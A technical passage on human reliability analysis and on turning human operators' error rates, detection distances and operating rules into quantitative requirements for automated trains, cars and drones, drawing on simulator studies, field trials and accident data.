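The number of crews limits what such a study can prove. When none of 14 crews fails, the true HEP could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13, according to the NRC's statistical analysis. The researchers therefore gave more weight to whether the analysts ranked the actions correctly by difficulty, which they could judge from recordings and interviews as well as from failures. Showing with 95% confidence that an HEP is below 0.001 would have taken about 3,000 attempts without a failure. The studies can show that an estimate is far too low for a difficult task, but they cannot confirm the very small HEPs comparable with the stricter safety integrity levels.

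Most methods had been used by only one team, so the researchers could not tell whether differences came from the methods or from the people applying them. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, had two or three teams apply each of four methods. They also let the analysts visit the plant and interview its trainers, which had not been possible in Norway.

| | International study | US study |
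|---|---|---|
| Crews | 14 | 4 |
| Teams of analysts | 13 | 9 |
| Same method used by several teams | In one case | For every method |
| Plant visit for analysts | No | Yes |
| Typical spread of estimates for one action | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 30 times |

The teams in the US study generally gave higher HEPs to harder actions, and their estimates varied less than those in the international study. But some analysts took part in both studies and may have learned from the first. For the easiest action, a tube rupture without complications, the highest and lowest estimates still differed by a factor of about 1,000. All four crews failed the hardest action, and only the teams using ASEP gave estimates for it that did not look too low.

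Forester and colleagues also found that teams sometimes reached similar numbers for different reasons. Both ASEP teams interviewed trainers about the hardest scenario. One concluded that the crews' experience would help them diagnose the problem, while the other concluded that their training was inadequate. For another action, the teams heard the same account of the crews' training, but only one thought the training would help in such a difficult situation.

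The reasons behind an HEP matter when an engineer uses it to decide what to automate. For one action in the US study, an ASEP team attributed almost the entire HEP to carrying out the steps, although the scenario was hard mainly because of the diagnosis. An engineer who relied on that analysis might automate the steps and leave the crew with the diagnosis, which they were likely to get wrong. HRA is thus better at identifying difficult tasks than at estimating the probability of failure, and even a plausible probability may be attributed to the wrong part of a task.

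The choice of method is still a practical question for plant owners. *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation* (Kancev and Hausherr, 2025) examines how the choice between two methods changes the calculated risk of core damage at the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland.

### When one error follows another

A driver who misses a yellow light because of tiredness or a low sun may miss the red light after it for the same reason. If the HEP for each error is 0.01, the driver misses both lights once in 10,000 times when the errors are independent, but once in 100 times when the first error makes the second certain. This link between errors is called dependence, and THERP has five levels of it. In the table, *N* is the HEP for the second action on its own.

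| Dependence | HEP for the second action after a first error | With N = 0.01 | Probability of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.51 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

When *N* is small, the level of dependence almost entirely determines the second HEP. Under high dependence, that HEP is about one half whether the action is easy or fairly difficult. Analysts usually choose the level by asking whether the same people perform both actions, in the same place and within a short time.

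The international study allowed a rare test of these rules. The seven crews that failed to switch to the other way of cooling the reactor before the steam generators ran dry all did so before the second deadline, when the core would have been damaged. Most teams of analysts had used THERP's rules and expected more failures, with one estimating an HEP of 0.31.

The seven crews' successes are evidence against high dependence. If half of such crews failed the second time, all seven would succeed less than 1% of the time. The results do not rule out moderate dependence. At that level about one crew in seven fails, so all seven would still succeed about a third of the time. The NRC suggests that analysts pay more attention to what changes between two actions. By the second deadline, the crews had new readings and conditions to respond to, which could lead them to correct the first error even though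 the same people were working in the same room.

Ignoring dependence between errors can make their combined probability too low. Three errors with HEPs of 0.01 have a combined probability of one in a million if treated as independent, which may be much too optimistic for a single tired crew. Analysts can guard against this by setting a minimum for the combined probability. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) examines this practice. A minimum of one in 100,000 would raise the result in this example tenfold. The minimum limits overconfidence, but it is set by convention rather than measured.

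When a camera replaces the driver, its errors in successive images are also dependent, because whatever hid a person in one image will probably hide them in the next. Multiplying the miss rates of single images would therefore greatly underestimate the probability of missing the person in every image.

### Tasks shared with AI

Human reliability analysis becomes harder when an operator and an AI system share a task. The usual methods have no generic task or performance shaping factor for AI, so the analyst has to fit it into an existing category. Skogstad and colleagues suggest that the analyst could treat the AI as part of the displays and controls, as a source of complexity, or as something the operator needs training for. It might also count as teamwork if people came to treat such systems more like colleagues.

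None of these categories comes with numbers derived from work with AI. A method may double the HEP for a poor display, for example, but a hard-to-read display causes different errors from a system that gives clear, convincing but wrong advice. If analysts keep using the present kind of method at all, Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new task types and factors designed for AI. They also point out that a system that continues to learn can change after the analysis, which would make the HEP out of date.

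The person's HEP may change as well. Suppose that a driver working alone misses one obstacle in 100, and that the railway adds a detector that misses one in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one missed obstacle in 100,000, but this is correct only if the driver watches as carefully as before and the driver's misses are unrelated to the detector's. If both miss the same obstacles in fog, the true figure could be as high as one in 1,000, the same as for the detector alone. Skogstad and colleagues warn that analysts can easily be too optimistic about people who rarely have to act but must still take control when needed.

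Automation can also make a task harder just when the operator has to act. Skogstad and colleagues cite the airline pilot Chesley Sullenberger, who described how a late change of runway now requires the crew to reset several systems. A skilled pilot could once have worked out the new approach faster and with less effort. An HEP measured before the automation arrived would not reflect this extra work.

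AI might also improve the estimates. Xiao and colleagues review systems that use sensors and wearable devices to look for signs of fatigue, stress and overload in working operators. They expect that combining such data with models of human thinking would make predictions of error much more accurate, provided that researchers can obtain better data, make the algorithms transparent and validate the results. Getting better data is the main obstacle. A sensor may show that a driver is tired, but converting this into an HEP still requires a record of how often tired drivers miss a signal. Even without AI, HRA struggles to be accurate partly because it lacks data and validated models, according to *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis* (Levine, 2025).

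Another approach replaces the fixed tables with a simulation. A computer model of the crew operates a model of the plant many times, and the analyst counts how often the crew fails. In one such program, some simulated operators keep looking for confirmation long after the evidence is clear, others jump from one diagnosis to the next, and still others keep their first diagnosis despite contrary evidence. Its developers based response times on expert judgement and then calibrated them with recordings from the Halden crews.

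Skogstad and colleagues see the arrival of AI as a possible reason to move to methods of this kind. An analyst could connect a real AI system to the simulated crew and repeat the test after every update, which would address the problem of a changing system. The simulated crew would still need to react realistically to wrong advice, and researchers can only learn how real operators react by observing them with the same system.

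## Skill-based performance: measuring how well people detect and react

An experimenter can measure skill-based performance by controlling when a signal appears and timing the response. The most detailed public measurements of how well drivers watch the track come from ATO-Sense, a German research project that used train drivers' eyesight and reactions as a starting point for automatic train operation (ATO). The Technical University of Berlin and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) each ran a simulator study with qualified drivers. Tagiew and Balaji published the combined dataset of 711 reactions by 43 drivers.

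### The ATO-Sense experiments

The drivers operated a simulated train and sounded the horn whenever they saw a cube on or beside the track. The cubes were 90 or 180 cm high, roughly the heights of a child and an adult. Some were bright orange, like a German railway safety vest, and others were brown, with about half as much contrast against the background. Each cube appeared about 800 m ahead on straight track while the train travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h.

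The researchers also varied the train protection. On one route the drivers used PZB, the German system that supervises a train only at certain points along the line. On another they used the European Train Control System (ETCS), which shows signals on a display in the cab. On the third they drove on sight, at up to 40 km/h with no technical protection. The researchers left out unrealistic combinations, such as driving on sight at 100 km/h.

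| | TU Berlin | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 18 | 25 |
| Reactions in the dataset | 287 | 424 |
| Average professional experience | 7.3 years | 9.9 years |
| Cubes planned per driver | 17 | 18 |
| Position of the cubes | Beside the track, up to 3 m from its centre | On the track, moving aside just before the train arrived |

Cogan and Milius (2024), in *Train Driver Visual Performance*, analysed the Berlin results with a statistical model that estimates each factor's effect while holding the other factors constant. Drivers took 49% longer to react to a small cube than to a large one, and 22% longer when the contrast was low. Compared with 100 km/h, they took 43% longer at 40 km/h and 31% less time at 160 km/h.

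Drivers react faster at higher speeds, partly because an object ahead grows more quickly in their view. A cube that appears at 800 m doubles in apparent size within 14 seconds at 100 km/h, but takes 36 seconds at 40 km/h. Earlier research also found that drivers look less from side to side as speed increases, which keeps their eyes closer to the track.

The DLR study found effects in the same directions, but the effect of size was much larger. *When Something Is in the Way* (Wasle, Goralzik and colleagues, 2023) reports a median reaction time of 4.9 seconds for small cubes and 1.5 seconds for large ones. Drivers in Berlin typically needed about 5 to 13 seconds, depending on the conditions.

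Part of this difference probably comes from the screens. A real 90 cm cube at 800 m would span about 3.9 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). In Berlin, the small cube spanned 3.8 arcminutes when it appeared. At DLR it spanned 6.7, as a real cube would at about 460 m. The cube looked much larger to the DLR drivers from the start, and it stood directly on the track. An average of all 711 reaction times would mix two different visual tasks.

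The effect of train protection remains unclear. DLR's drivers reacted faster when driving on sight, while the Berlin study found no significant difference. Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, studied all 43 drivers and called the effect inconclusive. The experiments could hardly have settled the question, because the PZB route had more curves, buildings and vegetation than the ETCS route, only the ETCS route included speeds of 160 km/h, and all drivers drove on sight last, when they already had practice.

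### What the simulator leaves out

The drivers knew that cubes would appear, and in Berlin they met one about every 4 km on the PZB route. A real driver may watch for months without seeing anything on the track. Each test drive lasted 10 to 35 minutes, so the drivers had little time to tire or lose attention. Both differences probably make the measured reactions faster than those on a real line.

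The researchers also told the drivers to sound the horn for every cube, whether or not it seemed dangerous, and not to brake. This simple rule leaves almost nothing to decide, so the reaction time mainly reflects how quickly a driver notices an object. On a real line, the driver also has to judge whether the shape ahead is a person, whether it is too close to the track and whether to brake. The cubes were also easier to see than people, since a square 180 cm wide covers several times the area of a standing adult.

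Wasle and colleagues also showed videos from the simulator to people who were not train drivers, and analysed 925 reactions from 68 of them. Their median reaction times were 4.3 seconds for small cubes and 1.5 seconds for large ones, close to the train drivers' times. Among the drivers, reaction time barely correlated with years of experience. The experiment apparently measured ordinary eyesight and attention, and very little of what drivers learn on the job, such as where people tend to cross the line.

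The most serious omission for a safety requirement is the number of cubes that drivers missed. According to Tagiew and Balaji, neither the cleaned data nor the project's final report, Milius, Cogan and colleagues (2025), *Funktionale Anforderungen an Sensorik und Logik einer ATO-Einheit*, gives this number. If every driver had completed every route, the two studies would have produced 756 reactions, 45 more than the dataset contains. The Berlin team excluded five of these because the train's speed was wrong. At DLR, the missing reactions are spread almost evenly over all the conditions on a route, which suggests that the researchers lost whole runs. The rest could be missing because of technical faults or because drivers missed the cubes.

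Even if drivers missed none of the 711 cubes, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, and that rate would apply to drivers who were expecting a cube every few minutes. The data therefore provide reaction times but no human error probability.

The DLR team removed horn signals that drivers gave when no cube was visible, so the data don't provide a rate of false alarms either. For machines, Tagiew cites a German project's proposed limit of one false emergency braking in 10,000 hours, and suggests one false horn signal in 100 hours. The 43 drivers spent only about 50 hours in the simulators, far too little to show whether a person could meet the limit for braking.

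### Reaction time, distance and time to arrival

An engineer can measure how well a driver detects an obstacle by reaction time, by the distance to the obstacle when the driver notices it, or by the time to arrival, which is how long the train would then take to reach it without braking. The choice of metric can reverse a conclusion. The next table converts the Berlin drivers' average reaction times for a small orange cube into the other two metrics, assuming that the cube appeared at exactly 800 m and the train kept its speed. The last column shows the train's braking distance at 0.8 m/s².

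| Speed | Reaction time | Distance left | Time to arrival | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h (PZB) | 10.8 s | 680 m | 61 s | 80 m |
| 100 km/h (PZB) | 5.8 s | 640 m | 23 s | 480 m |
| 160 km/h (ETCS) | 4.6 s | 600 m | 13 s | 1,230 m |

Drivers have the shortest reaction times at 160 km/h, but they perform worst at that speed when measured by distance or time to arrival, because the train covers more ground before they react. Distance and time to arrival are the measures that matter for safety, because the train needs enough room to brake. At 40 km/h the slowest reaction in the table leaves 600 m to spare, while at 160 km/h even an instant reaction at 800 m would come too late.

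Each metric also fails in some conditions. Tagiew and Balaji point out that distance is not very useful when an obstacle appears suddenly. If a person steps onto the track 50 m ahead, the driver cannot notice them from farther away. Reaction time suits this case, but it can be measured only if the moment the obstacle appears is known. A fallen tree on a long straight has no such moment, because it becomes visible gradually as the train approaches. Time to arrival depends so strongly on speed that results from different speeds are hard to compare.

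The simplest metric is whether the driver detected the obstacle, which is how railway standards define a human error probability. Tagiew considers a yes/no miss rate unsuitable for obstacles on open lines. A driver who notices a tree at 50 m has detected it, but much too late to stop. A yes/no measure becomes useful once it includes a deadline, such as noticing the tree while the train can still stop in front of it. Recording detection distances lets analysts check this for any train and speed, which they can't do from a count of hits and misses alone.

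### Detection distances on real track

Several field trials measured these distances. Tagiew and Balaji collected the results, and some appear below. The last column applies them to a train at 100 km/h whose driver takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.8 m/s².

| Object | Detection distance | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, day (Germany) | 400 m (median) | 53 km/h |
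| Adult-sized target, day (Russia) | 323 m (mean) | 67 km/h |
| Passenger car, day (Germany) | 300 m (median) | 70 km/h |
| Person, day (Germany) | 240 m (median) | 79 km/h |
| Child-sized target, day (Russia) | 186 m (mean) | 85 km/h |
| Person or car, night (Germany) | Under 60 m (median) | Almost 100 km/h |

For the person at 240 m, the calculation goes as follows. A speed of 100 km/h is 27.8 m/s, so the train travels 56 m during the reaction and has 184 m left for braking. It needs 27.8² / (2 × 0.8), or about 480 m, to stop. The speed after 184 m of braking is

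√(27.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 184) = 21.8 m/s,

or about 79 km/h. To stop in time, the train could be going no faster than about 65 km/h. At night, with 60 m of warning, the limit would be about 30 km/h.

The horn may help this person more than the brake. If the driver sounds it when starting to brake, the person has about 7 seconds to get off the track, and braking contributes less than one of those seconds. At night the train arrives almost as soon as the horn sounds.

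Braking too late to avoid a collision can still reduce harm, so a metric that counts only avoided collisions misses the benefit of slowing down. Of the 695 people accidentally killed or seriously injured by moving trains in the EU in 2021, 36.5% survived, although a German standard that Tagiew refers to treats a collision between a train and a person as fatal at any speed. For car occupants, the same standard assumes a fatal outcome only above 40 km/h.

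Drivers reacted at much shorter distances in the field trials than in the Berlin simulator, where they typically reacted with about 600 m to go. A requirement based on the simulator would be more than twice as demanding as one based on the German trial with a person. The difference in size between a cube and a person explains some of this gap. Contrast also matters. In another German trial, drivers saw a 0.4 m² rectangle from more than 750 m at 30% contrast, but from only 240 m at 8%.

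Detection distances in accident records are even shorter. In Japanese statistics, drivers noticed fallen trees at a median of 60 m and fallen rocks at 30 m. Such records would be a poor benchmark for normal detection because they mostly contain obstacles that drivers saw too late and leave out cases where the driver stopped in time.

### Median or percentile

A median does not show how widely the results varied. In the Russian trial, drivers noticed the adult-sized target at distances between 147 and 600 m. With the same train as before, the driver who noticed it at 600 m would stop in time, but the one who noticed it at 147 m would hit it at about 90 km/h. Before the results can be used to set a requirement, someone has to decide which part of this range the automated system must match.

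Tagiew's metric works with any percentage of detected obstacles, and Cogan and Milius's model allows the same calculation for drivers. At 100 km/h with PZB, it gives the probability that a driver has not yet reacted to a large orange cube after *t* seconds as

P(t) = exp{ −(t / 6.32)^1.85 }

For a small cube, 9.4 replaces 6.32. After 10 seconds, drivers have not reacted to the large cube in 10% of cases and to the small cube in 33%. The table shows the distance left when drivers have reacted to a given share of the cubes, derived from the curves.

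| Share of cubes detected | Large cube | Small cube |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 660 m | 590 m |
| 90% | 520 m | 390 m |
| 95% | 480 m | 330 m |
| 99% | 400 m | 200 m |

For the small cube, the benchmark is 590 m at the median and 200 m at the 99% level. A machine that detected every cube at exactly 500 m and braked at once would fail a requirement based on the drivers' median, although it would always stop in time. The drivers would react too late to stop for a small cube in about 24% of cases, even if they braked at the moment they sounded the horn.

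This example is plausible because, according to Tagiew, detection distances vary much less for computer vision systems than for people. Comparing medians would put such a system at a disadvantage, while comparing at 99% would favour it.

The rows for 95% and 99% are less certain than the others. The Berlin study had only 15 to 18 reactions for each combination of conditions, so the far end of the curve depends mostly on the formula the researchers chose. They used a Weibull distribution, which they found fitted better than a lognormal distribution. A lognormal distribution would give different values for the rare, very slow reactions that matter most for safety.

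### How many collisions drivers avoid

The stopping calculation suggests that drivers often cannot avoid a collision even when they see the obstacle. *Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) tested this against accident records from a large European railway operator. Four of the six authors worked for Futurail, which develops driverless train technology and would benefit from a low human benchmark, but the paper sets out its assumptions and calculations.

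Railways record collisions but rarely record obstacles for which a driver stopped in time, so nobody knows how many obstacles there were. The researchers estimated the number by assuming that obstacles are equally common in all conditions and that drivers can never stop in time at night or in curves. The accident rate in those conditions would then equal the obstacle rate. Subtracting the accident rate by day on straight track would give the rate of collisions that drivers prevented there.

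The operator's list covered January 2022 to January 2024 and contained 921 accidents, of which 611 had a usable location. Straight track in daylight accounted for 41.55% of train running but only 33.72% of the accidents. The share of collisions avoided in good visibility is therefore

1 − (33.72 / 41.55) / (66.28 / 58.45) = 0.28

with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 40%. Because the method assumes that drivers avoid nothing in poor visibility, the share for all conditions is 0.28 × 0.42, or about 12%.

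The confidence interval covers only chance variation in the accident counts, and the assumptions could shift the result further. The researchers used a radius of 10 km to separate curves from straight track. On a curve that gentle, the track 480 m ahead lies only about 12 m to one side, where a driver on open ground would easily see it. If drivers do stop for some obstacles in curves, the true figures are higher than 28% and 12%.

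The assumption about obstacles could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Wild animals were among the most common causes of accidents, and if more of them are on the track at night, the method credits drivers with avoiding daytime collisions that were never likely. Comparing straight and curved track in daylight only removes this problem and gives 24% from the study's figures, which is close enough to the original estimate to suggest that animals at night do not explain the whole result.

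The 28% also depends on more than eyesight, including train speed, brakes and whether people heard the horn and moved away. The records cover people who may have intended to be hit, for whom even perfect detection might not have helped. Tagiew and Balaji consider safety records the most realistic source on human performance, ahead of simulators and field trials, because obstacles appear far more often in experiments than in reality. But records show the outcome for a whole railway, so an engineer cannot use the 28% to calculate the distance at which a camera must detect a person. Field trials can supply that distance, and simulators can show how it changes with size, contrast and speed.

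### A written-down driver for cars

Road regulators have gone further than railways and specified human driving performance in numbers. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2021, requires cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways to handle critical situations at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". It includes two computer models of this driver. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) explain in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* that the models separate crashes the automated car is expected to avoid from those nobody could reasonably prevent.

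The first model reacts in fixed steps. These are its values for a cut-in, in which a slower car moves over from the next lane.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Sideways movement that the driver ignores | Up to 0.375 m from the centre of the other car's lane |
| Time to perceive the risk | 0.4 s |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s |
| Condition for braking | Less than 2 s to a collision at the current speeds |
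| Braking | 7.6 m/s², reached after 0.6 s |

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and a car at 70 km/h cuts in. The gap shrinks by 8.3 m every second. It shrinks by 9.6 m during the model driver's 1.15 seconds of perception and delay, and by another 7 m while the driver brakes to the other car's speed. If the gap was at least 16.5 m when the other car moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, the crash counts as preventable. With a smaller gap, the automated car may crash and still match the benchmark.

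The result depends on every value in the table, and the regulation does not explain where the values come from. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested whether the models behave like real drivers in dangerous situations. They used 38 near-crashes from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in their everyday driving. In each, a car cut in and the driver behind braked and avoided a crash.

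The researchers reconstructed each event in a simulation, removed the driver's braking and let the car continue at a constant speed. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. They then ran the simulations with each model controlling the braking.

The first model braked in 34 events. In 27 of these it braked later than the real driver had, and the median difference across all 34 was half a second. It crashed three times, each time after the other car had moved sideways quickly. The model waits for the same distance and the same 1.15 seconds however abrupt the manoeuvre is. Real drivers seemed to respond to the movement itself, since 63% braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, compared with 35% for the model. In the example above, a driver who braked half a second earlier could avoid a crash from a gap of about 12.4 m. Any crash from a gap between 12.4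 and 16.5 m would count as unpreventable under the regulation, although this driver would have prevented it.

The second model predicts the paths of both cars and brakes gently or hard depending on the risk. It avoided all the crashes, but braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, with a median difference of 0.7 seconds. In one event, it braked for a car still two lanes away. Mattas and colleagues had already found, in recordings of ordinary motorway traffic, that this model often reacts to cars that never leave their lane. The model may be too strict as a benchmark, because slowing down at the slightest movement can prevent crashes that a careful person could not.

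The crash comparison favors the human drivers because the researchers selected only events in which the driver had avoided a crash. They also excluded events in which the driver was distracted or had steered to safety. Because drivers who braked late and crashed were missing from the sample, the remaining drivers look quicker than drivers in general. Olleja and colleagues acknowledge that future tests should include crashes. The first model's three crashes still count against it, however, because it is meant to represent an attentive and competent driver, and such drivers avoided crashing in all three events.

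One remedy is to have the model react to how fast the other car moves sideways. Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, reports that 0.15 m/s identified lane changes most accurately among the thresholds tested. Drivers who are keeping their lane stay below 0.17 m/s about 90% of the time, so a model with the 0.15 m/s threshold would still sometimes react to a car that is not changing lanes.

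## Rule-based performance: turning operating rules into testable requirements

Operating rules look like the easiest part of an operator's job to automate because they are already written down. "Stop at a red signal" has a condition and an action, much like a line of software. Drivers' compliance also seems easy to measure, since a train either stops or doesn't.

Rulebooks are written for human readers. They can use words such as "safe" or "if necessary" because trained readers know roughly what these mean, and they can leave out exceptions that everybody knows. A motorist learns not to cross a solid line in the middle of the road, but will cross it slowly to get past a fallen branch. Rules can also conflict. A motorist at a red light with an ambulance behind has to know whether letting the ambulance through takes priority over obeying the light.

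Even the rule to stop at a red signal has an exception. A signaller may authorise a driver to pass a signal that has failed, so British railways record a "signal passed at danger" only if the train had no authorisation. An automated train that always waited for a red signal to change would block the line whenever a signal failed at red.

A requirement therefore has to specify both that the machine encodes the right rule, including its exceptions and its priority over other rules, and that it applies the rule reliably. Counting failures tests only how reliably the machine applies its rule, because a machine can score perfectly if it and the tester use the same wrong rule.

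### How often train drivers pass red signals

*At the limit?* (Harrison, Stow and colleagues, 2022), a British study from the University of Huddersfield and the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), estimated the human error probability (HEP) for train drivers stopping at red signals in everyday service. Railways had long counted the red signals that trains passed without permission. To calculate an HEP, the researchers also needed the number of times that trains approached a red signal, which the industry had estimated from small surveys of drivers.

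*A method for classifying red signal approaches using train operational data* (Zhao, Stow and Harrison) explains how to obtain this number from a public data feed. The feed gives the times at which signals change and at which trains enter and leave each section of track, but not the trains' speeds or exact positions. The missing data matter because a signal is often red when a train enters the section but clears before the train has to stop, in which case the driver had no opportunity to make the error.

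To exclude such cases, the researchers assume that trains brake for red signals at 3% of gravity, or about 0.3 m/s². A train that enters the section at 72 km/h then needs at least 68 seconds to stop. If the signal clears after 50 seconds, the train probably never stopped, so the researchers do not count the approach. The method was correct for all 118 signals that the researchers logged during rides in drivers' cabs and for 35 stops that on-board recorders registered.

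The researchers applied it to 74 million approaches to 9,386 signals over 244 days, and found that trains stopped at red in about 5% of cases. The data came from 83 of Britain's 160 signalling areas. Scaled up to the whole network and a full year, this makes roughly 11 million stops at red signals. (The paper's abstract mentions 94 million approaches, which would make it 14 million.)

Drivers pass one red signal in every 43,000 they approach, a human error probability (HEP) of 0.000023, according to data from Harrison and colleagues cited by Hyatt and McCulloch (2025) in *Human Factors in Accident and Incident Investigation and Reporting*. At that rate, the estimated 11 million stops a year would produce about 250 errors, which is consistent with the 250 to 300 the railway records. The HEP is several hundred times lower than the 0.02 that HEART assigns to a routine, well-practised action,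 perhaps partly because a yellow light usually warns the driver before the red one. A machine that overlooked one red signal in 1,000 would make the error 43 times as often as drivers do.

Freight drivers have higher error rates than passenger drivers. RSSB's *Signals Passed at Danger* attributes this partly to freight trains' brakes, which are weaker and take longer to apply, so drivers have more opportunity to misjudge the stopping distance. Many freight trains also run at night, when drivers are more likely to be tired. Empty passenger trains, which mostly run early or late in the day, also have a higher error rate than those carrying passengers.

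Freight trains meet 2.3 times as many red signals per mile as passenger trains, and empty passenger trains more than 4.5 times as many. Counting errors per mile would therefore make their drivers look more error-prone than they are. Counting errors per red signal removes this effect, and freight drivers still have the highest error rate.

Harrison and colleagues conclude that drivers are approaching the accepted limits of human performance. The Office of Rail and Road took the same view in its *Annual report of health and safety on Britain's railways 2023 to 2024*, and expects no significant change until the industry agrees on a common approach to train protection. But the "limit" is the human error probability for this task in RARA, the railway version of HEART, which is an accepted estimate that nobody has measured as a ceiling. The error rate also changes with conditions. RSSB found that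 in spring and summer, each additional degree Celsius was associated with about 2.5% more signals passed at danger. The rate of one in 43,000 applies to drivers with today's signals, brakes and working hours, and better equipment could improve it even if the drivers stayed the same.

The causes of the errors also matter when the figure is used as a benchmark. Investigators had classified the causes of 456 of the 965 signals passed at danger in Britain between April 2021 and February 2025. Hyatt and McCulloch report that 71% involved a slip or lapse and 22% involved a wrong decision. One driver was trying to work out whether a train on the next line was carrying passengers, because it might delay the driver on the way to a social event. Another decided against using the emergency brake, believing the train would stop in time without it.

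Most errors in a task that looks rule-based are therefore skill-based. A machine won't be distracted by thoughts of a social event, but it may misread a signal in low sun that a driver might read correctly. Even if both pass one in 43,000 red signals, they will probably do so in different places.

The count also treats all errors alike, although some trains overrun the signal by a few metres and others run into the path of another train. At Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, a train passed a red signal at 41 mph and collided with an express, killing 31 people. A requirement for a machine should therefore limit the distance of overruns as well as their number.

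### Turning "well clear" into numbers

Many operating rules, unlike a rule to stop at a red signal, depend on a judgement that someone has to define before a machine can follow them. US aviation law requires pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft and to stay "well clear" of them. The law gives no distance, so each pilot judges what is safe by looking out of the window. A drone has no pilot on board to make that judgement, so its equipment needs a definition of "well clear" it can calculate.

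In *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation*, Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes (2011) proposed basing the definition on the risk of collision. According to *Characterizing the Effects of a Vertical Time Threshold*, the definition also had to be compatible with the collision avoidance systems that aircraft already carry. Otherwise a drone could keep a distance it calculated to be safe and still set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit.

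Researchers compared several definitions, partly by estimating how likely two aircraft were to collide from different relative positions. They recommended one to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and to RTCA, an organisation that develops US standards for aircraft equipment. After both had given feedback, they agreed on a final version, which is part of RTCA's standard DO-365 for drones that share airspace with other aircraft. A drone is no longer well clear of another aircraft when three conditions are true at the same time:

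| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Difference in height | 450 ft (137 m) or less |
| Predicted horizontal distance when the aircraft pass each other | 4,000 ft (1.2 km) or less |
| Modified time until they meet | 35 seconds or less |

The simplest measure of time would be the distance between the aircraft divided by the speed at which they approach each other. But two aircraft on almost parallel paths can be dangerously close and still have minutes left by this measure. The standard therefore uses a modified time:

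modified time = (r² − D²) / (r × v)

Here *r* is the horizontal distance, *v* is the closing speed and *D* is 4,000 ft. Once the aircraft are within 4,000 ft of each other, the time condition counts as met however slowly they approach.

Suppose two aircraft at the same height fly straight towards each other at a combined speed of 300 knots, or about 506 ft per second. The modified time reaches 35 seconds when they are about 18,600 ft (5.7 km) apart. At a combined speed of 100 knots, it reaches 35 seconds at about 7,900 ft (2.4 km). The definition therefore requires more distance when the aircraft are closing faster and have less time to react. A sensible pilot would also keep more distance in that case, but an engineer can check the definition in a simulation.

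Such simulations can also change the definition. Some aircraft do not broadcast their position, so a drone has to find them with its own radar. In many simulated encounters with such aircraft, four candidate definitions proved about equally safe, but the alerts worked better without a time condition. The requirements also assume that the drone flies no faster than 200 knots, so that its radar can detect these aircraft far enough away. Unlike the law for pilots, which mentions neither radar nor a transponder, the drone's version of the rule depends on both, because its designers had to specify what the drone could detect and in what conditions. Small drones need another version, and AOPA's *Safe separation defined* reports that US researchers have drawn up a working definition for them.

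The conversion also lost some of the pilot's judgment. A pilot may leave extra room for an aircraft that is turning unpredictably, while the formula assumes that both aircraft will continue in straight lines. The limits are based on collision risk and compatibility with other equipment, so they do not necessarily match the distances that pilots keep. A drone that passes another aircraft 3,500 ft away at the same height breaks its rule, even though a pilot who did the same may have obeyed the law.

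While the standard was being developed, some members of the RTCA committee questioned whether the equipment would be as safe as a pilot who sees and avoids other aircraft, since it had no explicit collision avoidance function and only guided the drone back to being well clear. They also objected that they had no formal safety analysis to work from and no overall performance requirement from which to derive the detailed ones. The FAA then set up a panel to examine the risks. The three limits define when a drone has come too close, but no overall requirement had yet set how often it may do so.

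### Reflexive and evaluated reactions on the railway

Engineers are still working out which rules driverless trains need. *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (Thiyagarajan, Le Maguet et al., 2023) describes what a train at GoA3 or GoA4 should do when it meets an unplanned obstacle or event. Rail companies and research institutes consolidated 59 situations into 21. For each one, they recorded the starting conditions, the steps that follow, the end state and the train's chain of reactions.

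The underlying design has separate functions for reflexive and evaluated reactions. A reflexive reaction is immediate, such as braking when something appears on the track, while an evaluated reaction follows the train's assessment of the incident. An engineer can time a reflexive reaction, as the ATO-Sense researchers did with drivers. For an evaluated reaction, the engineer also needs to know whether the assessment was right.

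Flooding shows how much can depend on that assessment. One use case covers water that the train cannot pass, and another covers water that it can pass at reduced speed. Both reactions are easy to write as rules, but the system must first determine which case applies. A driver can judge this from experience, but an automated system needs a measurable limit, such as a maximum water depth above the rails, and a sensor that can measure the depth from far enough away. Damage to the overhead power line raises the same problem, with one use case for damage that blocks the train and another for damage it can pass slowly.

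A driver who sees a fire beside the track can slow down or stop and call the signaller. Thiyagarajan and colleagues divide the response to such a fire into six use cases. Trackside equipment or the train itself may detect the fire. An incident manager then coordinates the response, in which the operations manager, the train and a remote driver also have roles. Requirements for the automated system have to specify who sends which message to whom and how quickly. The driver's rulebook could largely omit these details because one person did most of the work.

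Some rules are needed only because the train drives itself. It has to lower its top speed when its sensors have a shorter range than usual, and check that its horn is working. Other tasks, such as predicting how a pedestrian will behave, may need their own safety analysis. The project left the detailed risk assessment to a later stage, so the use cases describe what the train should do but not yet how reliably it must do it.

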